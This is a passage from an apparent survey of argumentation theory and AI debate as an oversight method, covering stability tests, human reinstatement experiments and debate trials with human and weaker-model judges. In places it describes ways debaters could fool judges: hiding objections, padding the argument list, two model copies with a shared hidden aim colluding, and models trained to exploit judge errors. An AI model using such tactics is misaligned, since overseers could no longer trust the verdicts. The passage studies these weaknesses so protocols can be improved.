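Baumann and Brewka's theorem also assumes that a suitable attacker exists and that the rules allow it. Prakken (2023) points out in *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics* that nobody can attack an argument built only from axioms and strict rules. The judge's final test in the prime-counting debate is similar, if the judge calculates correctly. Prakken requires every addition to come from a "universal" framework of possible arguments. In medical diagnosis or a criminal investigation,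 general knowledge may stay the same while new observations are gathered, which limits what can be added. In ordinary debates, people can often say and challenge anything, so the universal framework rules out very little.

### Justified now or warranted in the end

Further reasoning can change a verdict even if no new information arrives. Pollock calls a conclusion justified if it is undefeated in the reasoning so far, and warranted if it would remain undefeated after all the reasoning that the same information allows. If Bob has the log but has not noticed that it contradicts the diff, *a* may be justified but is not warranted. If nobody has opened the log, *a* may be warranted on the information available and still be defeated when someone reads it.

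A judge who waits for proof of warrant may wait forever, because no procedure can always confirm that a conclusion in first-order logic has no defeater. Pollock argues that people draw conclusions in order to act, so they have to act on what they are justified in believing, even if more reasoning would sometimes have changed their minds.

If the evidence is still tied when the time comes to act, Pollock (1994) says in *Justification and Defeat*, the reasoner should withhold belief and choose an action by its expected value. Suppose a doctor cannot tell which of two diseases a patient has. If both are mild when left untreated and the wrong treatment would do serious harm, the doctor should not pick a treatment at random.

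If a judge cannot wait for warrant, how the judge reaches a verdict matters more. Loui (1992), in *Process and Policy*, treats rules that can conflict as policies, which are inputs to a process of deliberation. He argues that debate-like protocols suit this process when resources are limited and the reasoner has to search one step at a time. Prakken (1998), in *Formalizing Practical Argumentation*, summarises the view, shared by Loui and others, that a decision is rational if it comes from a fair and effective procedure. Researchers had designed nonmonotonic logics for reasoners with limited resources, but these logics take a lot of computation, so Loui wanted the procedure to handle those limits instead of the logic.

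Prakken's 2001 paper defines two properties that a debate protocol should have. A protocol is sound if the proponent wins only when her opening argument is provable from what the players have said. It is fair if, once her argument is provable, she can win any continuation in which nobody adds information. Prakken proved that a protocol can have both properties if players may return to earlier moves and each new move must change whether the opening argument currently stands. A fixed cut-off can be unfair by this standard. If the debate ends just after Bob's objection, Alice may lose even though she could have answered him with evidence already on the record.

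### Listing what may still turn up

A judge who knows which arguments might still appear can check whether any of them would matter. Incomplete argumentation frameworks make this possible. They have four parts:

- A, the arguments that certainly exist
- A?, the arguments that may or may not exist
- R, the certain attacks, each of which is present whenever both its arguments are
- R?, the uncertain attacks, for instance between two records that may or may not describe the same edit

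A completion settles every uncertain item, which leaves an ordinary framework. An argument is possibly accepted if the judge would accept it in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if the judge would accept it in all of them. Acceptance can also be credulous or sceptical, so there are four questions to ask about an argument. According to Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues in *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, an argument that is not even possibly credulously accepted is hopeless, and one that is necessarily sceptically accepted is safe however the uncertain items are settled.

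Suppose Alice has just said that the edit to the tests only corrected a typo. The arguments *a*, *b* and *c* are certain, but nobody has opened two of the records:

- **d**: The log may show that the edit did more than correct a typo. If so, *c* and *d* attack each other.
- **s**: A review record may show that an engineer found the edited tests as strict as the originals. If so, *s* attacks *b*.

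There are four completions. Under grounded semantics, *a* has the following status in each:

| | The log does not contradict the diff | The log contradicts the diff |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's review exists | in | in |
| There is no such review | in | undecided |

So *a* is possibly accepted but not necessarily accepted. In *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2023) call an argument stable if it has the same status in every completion. (This is unrelated to stable sets.) An uncertain item is relevant if settling it can help make the argument stable.

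Both records are relevant. If the developer opens the log first and it does not contradict the diff, *a* is stable and the review no longer matters. If the developer finds the engineer's review first, the log no longer matters. A report that the patch slows the program down would not be relevant, because no chain of attacks leads from it to *a*. The developer cannot use relevance to decide which record to open first, because the framework does not include probabilities or the effort of checking each record.

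A judge who used credulous acceptance under preferred semantics could stop immediately, because one preferred set contains *a* even if the log contradicts the diff and there is no review. A judge with a weaker standard can stop sooner, but has no better evidence for the patch.

### How hard the test is

With k uncertain items, there can be 2ᵏ completions, or about a million when k is 20. The table gives the complexity results Odekerken and colleagues report for problems about whether *a* is "in". Each problem is complete for the class shown.

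| Semantics | Is the acceptance of *a* stable? | Is an uncertain item relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | coNP | NP |
| Preferred, at least one set | Π₂ | Σ₂ |
| Preferred, every set | Π₂ | Σ₃ |
| Stable, at least one set | Π₂ | Σ₂ |
| Stable, every set | coNP | Σ₂ |

Under grounded semantics, Bob can refute a claim of stability by naming one completion in which *a* is not accepted, and the judge can check that completion quickly. Under preferred semantics, testing whether credulous acceptance is stable is harder than testing credulous acceptance itself, which is NP-complete, because the question becomes "for every completion, is there a set?" Testing whether sceptical acceptance is stable is no harder than testing sceptical acceptance itself. Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe explain in *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* that the sceptical question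 already starts with "for every", so "for every completion" can be combined with it.

The test becomes much easier if every argument belongs to either Alice or Bob and neither may attack their own arguments. This is an inference from the definitions. In such a debate, Bob's additions can only hurt *a* and Alice's can only help it, so the judge needs to check only the completion that is worst for Alice, which includes every argument and attack that Bob might still add and none that Alice might. If *a* is accepted there, it is accepted in every completion. In the patch example, the log contradicts the diff in the worst completion and there is no review. This leaves *a* undecided, so its acceptance is not stable. The shortcut takes polynomial time under grounded and preferred semantics, but it does not work if some arguments belong to neither side.

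### Fraud complaints to the Dutch police

The Dutch police use a stability test in a system that takes complaints about online trade fraud, for instance from a buyer who paid for goods that never arrived. The system asks the person questions and uses the answers to build arguments from premises and rules, as in ASPIC+. It can stop asking once no further answer could change its conclusion.

Odekerken and colleagues report that hundreds of people have used the system every day since its launch in September 2019. This suggests that stability tests are practical for daily use, at least in a narrow field. But the number of users does not show how many questions the test saves or how often the conclusions are correct. A stable conclusion can still be wrong if someone gives a false answer or the rules omit an exception.

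The police can use this test because the list of possible arguments is limited. The rules are already in the system, and the uncertain items depend on the answers to known questions. The person making the complaint is also not an opponent looking for an objection the designers did not expect.

### A fixed number of rounds or a stability test?

The AI debate protocols described earlier limit the number of statements or rounds in advance. This makes the effort required predictable and does not require a list of possible arguments. In the prime-counting debate, the limit does no harm because the judge can test the final claim. In a free-form debate, the limit may cut off a decisive reply or keep the debaters talking when nothing more they say could change the outcome.

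A stability test would avoid both problems, but it needs a bounded list of the arguments debaters might still make, and an open-ended debate has no such list. If debaters may add any argument they like, no accepted argument is ever stable, because someone could always add an unattacked objection to it.

For some questions, developers could agree in advance on a list of the evidence and types of argument to allow. In a debate about a patch, they could limit the evidence to the code, the logs and the review records. Before giving a verdict, the judge could ask each debater which records they still want to examine and what they expect to find, then open only the relevant ones.

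However, the debaters would have reasons to manipulate the list. If Alice bears the burden of proof and the judge requires stability, Bob can delay her win by adding far-fetched possibilities. He may also leave out an objection, either because he has not found it or because he would gain by hiding it. Suppose the judge has settled every question about the edited tests, but nobody has noticed that the patch writes passwords to a log file. Then *a* will pass the stability check, even though one more argument would defeat it.

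Obfuscated arguments cause a different problem. In the factoring example, a complete list would have to include every number that might divide x. The test would then correctly show that Alice's false claim is not stable, but it would give the same result if x were prime.

A judge with a limited budget could stop as soon as the verdict is stable or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the judge could give the developer a provisional verdict and a list of the relevant items that are still unresolved. The developer could then decide whether to have another record opened, install the patch anyway or leave it out. As in Pollock's medical example, the choice would depend on how much harm a mistake or a delay would cause.

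## Do human and AI judges weigh arguments as the theory says?

Semantics and stability tests both assume a judge who applies a fixed rule to a known set of arguments. People rarely judge disputes that way, and a language model that reads a transcript and names a winner may not either. Some researchers have tested whether people and models follow the theory by giving them small sets of arguments to evaluate. Others have studied the more practical question of how often a judge picks the right answer after a debate.

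### Do people trust a defended argument again?

Every standard semantics accepts an argument once something has defeated its only attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested whether people do the same. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and showed them six sets of arguments. One set was about a car:

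- **A**: The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- **B**: Someone changed the battery today, so it is working.
- **C**: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants rated the conclusion of A from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with A alone, then with B added, then with all three. The average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 when B was added and rose to 5.2 when C was added to counter B. The difference between 5.9 and 5.2 was statistically significant.

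The reply restored about 63% of the confidence that the objection had removed. Dung's semantics would restore all of it. The h-categoriser would restore a third, because the objection lowers argument A's score from 1 to 1/2 and the reply raises it to 2/3.

Part of the shortfall may come from weak replies. When another 18 people rated the conclusion of B, their average rating fell only from 5.1 to 4.1 after they read C, where 4 means "as false as true". Someone who still half believes B has a reason to doubt A. Rahwan and colleagues suggest instead that participants may ignore their own objections for the sake of the experiment, until the experimenter raises one and they start to think of others.

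In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the test with 130 people in each of three versions. When the arguments came one at a time, A's average rating was 5.61 alone and 5.21 after B and C. If the gap came from the surprise of an objection, it should have shrunk when people saw all three arguments at once, or when they read the general rules about batteries and garages beforehand. It did not shrink in either case. A's average rating was 5.12 when people saw everything at once, and reading the rules first raised the ratings at both stages by similar amounts.

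People may also have had a different graph in mind. B's claim is that the battery works and A's premise is that it does not, so each is a reason to doubt the other. In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) showed 27 students and 14 researchers in argumentation theory the arguments that Rahwan and colleagues had used in Dubai. Only 17% of the students and 44% of the researchers saw the attacks as one-way, as intended. If B and C attack each other, grounded semantics leaves A undecided, so the theory predicts a lower rating. The experiments therefore show that an answered objection still lowers people's confidence, but they do not show that people break Dung's rule.

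A debater who wants to persuade such a judge can exploit this effect whatever its cause. Bob gains from objections even when Alice refutes them, as he does under the h-categoriser. Alice also loses a little if she raises an objection herself to answer it. Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise designers of persuasive software to avoid topics that might reveal an objection, even when the software has a good reply. An honest debater who wants the judge to see the whole case would raise those topics anyway, and would be less persuasive as a result.

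### Which semantics predicts people's verdicts?

To tell the semantics apart, experimenters need cases where the semantics give different results. Rahwan and colleagues gave 47 more people either a simple reply to an objection or two replies that contradict each other, as Alice's two incompatible logs do. In one set, the objection was that Cody can fly because it is a bird. One reply said that Cody is a rabbit and the other that Cody is a cat. The contradictory replies restored confidence about as well as a single reply. This fits sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics but not grounded semantics, although a sample of 47 could easily miss a moderate difference.

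Cramer and Guillaume tested the same pattern on 60 of the 130 students in their main study at the University of Luxembourg. Working individually, students accepted, rejected or suspended judgement on each argument. They then discussed the arguments in small groups and answered again individually. The researchers counted only the final answers. In one set of arguments, an encyclopedia states that amylase is an enzyme and a 2006 article denies it. Two laboratories then correct the article, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is an inactive one.

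The comparison covers only the original argument and the objection to it, because the semantics agree about the two replies.

| Subject of the arguments | Answers matching preferred semantics | Answers matching grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| A calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The enzyme example contains information that the graph leaves out, so these results are weaker evidence against grounded semantics than they look. A laboratory can be wrong about whether amylase is active and still be right that it is an enzyme. But if one of Alice's logs is wrong about what the agent changed, it gives no assurance that the change was harmless. Although both cases have the same graph, we cannot infer from the students' confidence about enzymes whether they would install the patch.

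Another 25 students saw a case in which three arguments attack each other in a circle and each also attacks the objection to *a*. CF2 semantics accepts *a*, because choosing any one of the three defeats the objection. Grounded and preferred semantics leave *a* undecided. On *a* and the objection, 56% of the answers matched CF2, 12% matched grounded and preferred semantics, and 32% matched neither prediction. The test used only one set of arguments, so its wording may have affected the result. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that some students rejected *a* because it cited an encyclopedia from 1962.

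Their next study used larger graphs and a fictional setting, so that background knowledge would matter less. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019), 61 students looked for buried treasure on an island with the help of islanders who accused each other of being untrustworthy. For example, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy, Hans says that Irina is, and each names a place to dig. All the semantics accept Greg and Irina and reject Hans. The study had twelve graphs of three to eight arguments, and the students saw a drawing of each graph next to the text.

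| Semantics | Share of answers it predicted |
|---|---|
| CF2 | 75.5% |
| Grounded | 75.0% |
| Preferred | 68.4% |
| Semi-stable | 62.8% |
| Guessing among three answers | 33% |

CF2 and grounded semantics did not differ significantly, and both predicted people's answers better than the other semantics did. In a study a year earlier, grounded semantics had predicted almost none of the disputed answers about enzymes, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. The drawings of the graphs may also have mattered, but every group had them, so the later study cannot show whether they helped.

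Cramer and Guillaume found that these averages combine two strategies. Some students used a simple strategy that grounded semantics predicts very well, and others used a more demanding one that CF2 mostly predicts. Two careful people can therefore read the same debate, agree about every attack and still reach different verdicts. If a protocol depends on a particular semantics, the judge would have to learn it or a program would have to apply it.

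People's verdicts often agree with the theory when the material is simpler. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, presented formal arguments in plain English and found that people's verdicts matched the theory in most cases. Disagreement would not refute the theory. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that nobody gives up probability theory just because people reason badly about probabilities. These researchers also think that a theory of reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, so that people can follow it.

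### Can language models rank arguments?

Sanayei and colleagues gave four language models the text of debates, without saying which arguments attacked or supported which, and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They used Spearman's correlation to compare these rankings with the scores that QuAD computes from the full graph. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

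The average correlation on 19 short debates was 0.11 with a plain instruction. It rose to 0.46 with worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The same instructions gave 0.43 for an act of the play *Twelve Angry Men* with 11 arguments, but 0.28 and 0.33 for acts with 33 and 39. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all far behind the best models of late 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current judge could do.

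A low correlation also doesn't clearly show that the models judge badly. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so the QuAD scores did not depend on what the arguments said. A silly argument that nobody answers scores 0.5, while a sound argument with one silly objection scores 0.25. A model that ranks the sound argument higher is right, but its ranking lowers the correlation with QuAD. Sanayei and colleagues defend their choice by citing a 2022 study by Vesic and colleagues, which they say shows that QuAD's principles closely match people's judgments of strength. But people in ordinary debates also consider whether a premise is plausible, and equal base scores exclude that.

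*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that collects 46 tasks, such as finding premises, spotting fallacies and deciding whether one passage attacks or supports another. None of them tests whether a model can work out which arguments in a graph can be accepted together. This omission matters little for AI debate, because an ordinary program can compute most semantics for a short transcript if the judge supplies a correct list of attacks.

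### Agreement between AI judges

In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), six models judged 300 debates written by other models, with 20 or 40 arguments in each. In one condition, a judge read a whole debate and ranked its arguments directly. In the other, the judge scored every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 for how strongly one attacks the other, and a formula turned these scores into a ranking.

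The formula extends the h-categoriser by giving credit for defence:

s(a) = (1 + 0.6 × D) / (1 + A)

A is the sum of the strengths of *a*'s attackers, each multiplied by the score of its attack. D is the sum of the strengths of *a*'s defenders (the arguments that attack those attackers), each multiplied by the scores of the two attacks that connect it to *a*. A computer applies the formula repeatedly until the strengths stop changing.

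Misra and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Tau is 1 if both rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they do so for only half the pairs. Direct rankings by different judges had a tau of 0.34 in one set of debates and 0.31 in the other, so two judges put about two thirds of the pairs in the same order. With the formula, tau rose to about 0.62 in both sets, or 81% of pairs. When judges were only told what should make an argument strong, tau rose to 0.39 in one set and fell to 0.06 in the other.

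The differences could be large. In a debate with 20 arguments, five judges directly ranked an argument for requiring warrants for police searches 5th, 7th, 17th, 19th and 20th. With the formula, it came first for five of six judges and second for the other.

However, judges can agree without being accurate. Six judges who ranked arguments by length, for example, would agree perfectly. For a debate with 40 arguments, each judge gives 1,560 attack scores, and adding them up cancels random variation whether or not the scores are right. It does not cancel errors that all the models share, and models that learned from similar text probably share many. Misra and colleagues checked that their scoring method recovers pairs of points and counterpoints that people had written for a debating website. This is some evidence that the attack scores are accurate, but nobody has established a correct ranking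 for the 300 debates. The final scores also did not correlate with people's ratings of how convincing the arguments were. Misra and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure something other than persuasion. That is plausible, but scores that measured nothing useful would give the same result.

Under this formula, an argument can, oddly, be stronger after it is attacked and defended than if nobody had attacked it. In the patch example, if both attacks have a score of 1, then *c* has strength 1 and *b* has strength 1/2. The strength of *a* is (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 1/2), or about 1.07, which is more than the 1 it would have if Bob had never mentioned the edited tests. Alice would therefore gain by provoking a weak objection that she could refute. The people in Dubai, however, trusted a defended argument less than one that nobody had attacked.

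The judges' agreement might also disappear under Dung's semantics, which depend only on whether one argument attacks another, not on how strongly. The judges agreed fairly well on which attacks were stronger than others, but not on which were strong enough to count. When Misra and colleagues kept only the attacks that scored above 0.6 in one debate, the six judges' graphs were visibly different. A single missing attack can reverse a grounded verdict.

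### Trials that hide information from the judge

Trials of AI debate measure how often the judge picks the right answer, without representing the arguments as a graph. In many early trials, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. The experimenters assign the expert the right answer half the time.

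*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises this work together with 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. In all three, judges were more accurate after a debate than with a consultant. Many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can prevent that by pointing to the missing passage.

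But consultancy is a weak baseline. A judge who believes whatever the consultant says is right half the time, so a judge who could answer 60% of the questions alone would do worse by believing the consultant. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow as the experts get stronger, even if debate gets no better. A fairer comparison is double consultancy, in which two experts argue for opposite answers but do not respond to each other. Comparing debate with double consultancy shows whether the rebuttals help or only the second opinion does.

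Hiding a text from judges also limits what they can see rather than what they can understand. A judge who has not read a story can still understand a sentence from it once a debater quotes it. The 2018 experiment with six pixels also withheld information in this way. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including some where the judge had the same material as the debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate on those shared-material tasks could do worse than letting the judge answer directly. The early trials are therefore good evidence that debate reveals hidden facts, but weak evidence that it helps judges follow reasoning that is too hard for them.

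### People as judges

Recent trials with human judges have used real-world questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant contradicted a judge who was probably right. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial view. A second debater seems to protect people from being talked out of a true belief. But these judges could already answer nearly two thirds of the questions, and the evidence was the kind the public can understand. The trial is therefore better evidence about resistance to one-sided persuasion than about judging an expert whose work one cannot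 follow.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a trial designed to exclude judges who already knew the answers. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, a statistically significant change. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not significant. Because the debate judges started ten points lower and had more room to improve, the difference between the final scores (about nine points) is a more cautious estimate of the benefit.

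The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But the p-value for that change is 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of a real effect.

The contrast in the title matters for the rest of the field because experimenters often use weak models in place of people, as models are cheap and never tire. If people learn from debates that do not help weak models, trials with model judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. Such trials may also fail to reveal ways of misleading people that do not work on models.

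### Weaker models as judges

Jiang and colleagues paired weak judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B) with much stronger experts (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking). They kept 620 specialist multiple-choice questions on which two experts disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each expert defended its original answer for up to five turns. In Jiang and colleagues' alternative, the experts looked for the exact point on which they differed, and either could change its answer.

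The table gives the averages, along with two benchmarks that follow from how they selected the questions.

| How the judge chooses an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without help | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| By picking one of the experts' two answers at random | 50% |
| After double consultancy | 57.0% |
| After the experts try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| By always trusting the expert that is right more often | 64.6% |

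One of the two experts was always right, so a judge who learned only their answers and flipped a coin would have done as well as the judges who saw a debate. Debate's large advantage over the unaided judge therefore came from narrowing the choice to two answers. On average, the debates didn't help these judges pick the correct one. Judges did better with double consultancy, which suggests that the exchange of rebuttals confused them more than it informed them.

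Results varied widely around the averages. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 64% after debates between one pair of experts and 69% after debates between the other. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, both judges scored between 33% and 44% after debates, worse than a coin flip. Jiang and colleagues also tested judges of different strengths with one pair of experts. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about three points for stronger ones. Debate seems to need a judge who can follow at least part of the argument.

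The collaborative protocol avoids that requirement by taking most of the decision away from the judge. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The accuracy of 62.1% therefore largely measures how often the experts settled on the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and warn that experts may agree on a false answer. Two copies of a model with a shared hidden aim could exploit the protocol, because the judge would almost always approve whatever they agreed on.

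Zhang and colleagues did test deliberate dishonesty, though with one expert and no opponent. They instructed the expert model to defend wrong answers while another model questioned it, and the questioner rejected most of the defences in two stress tests. When the experts had no such instructions, the answers that survived questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

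### Wider gaps, shorter excerpts and training

All these trials use questions with known answers, because experimenters cannot otherwise tell which judgments are right. Developers want to use debate for questions that nobody can yet answer, so they have to extrapolate from small gaps in ability to larger ones. Engels and colleagues attempted this in 2025 by giving overseers and the systems they oversee ratings like those of chess players. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate had the highest success rate of the four oversight games tested at a given difference in ratings, but the rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Debate's ranking is encouraging, but the decline suggests that a protocol that works today may fail with a better debater.

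The judge in a recursive protocol sees only the last subclaim. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their ratings of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. This result matters for the sensitivity-based protocol, which relies on a correct final judgment. Small subclaims are easier to check only if a person can understand them without the rest of the argument.

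Judges need to be more reliable when their verdicts are used for training, because a debater that learns from verdicts will learn to exploit any regular mistake in them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore treats the judge's verdict as a reward label for a stronger model's answer. It compares the labels a weaker judge gives after a debate with labels based on consultancy or on the answer alone, and reports that debate gives better labels. Better labels are necessary, but this result does not show that they stay reliable after a model has trained against them for a long time.

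Shao and colleagues (2025) used a related arrangement to train models to write mathematical proofs. One model criticised a proof, and another checked whether the criticism was sound. The structure matches the patch example, with the proof as *a*, the criticism as *b* and the check as *c*. The check is needed because the critic could invent a fault, whether it is rejecting a good proof or giving a bad one the low mark it deserves. Mathematics suits this method well because the whole proof is on the page and each step is either valid or not, whereas a debate about a patch would also need someone to read the log.
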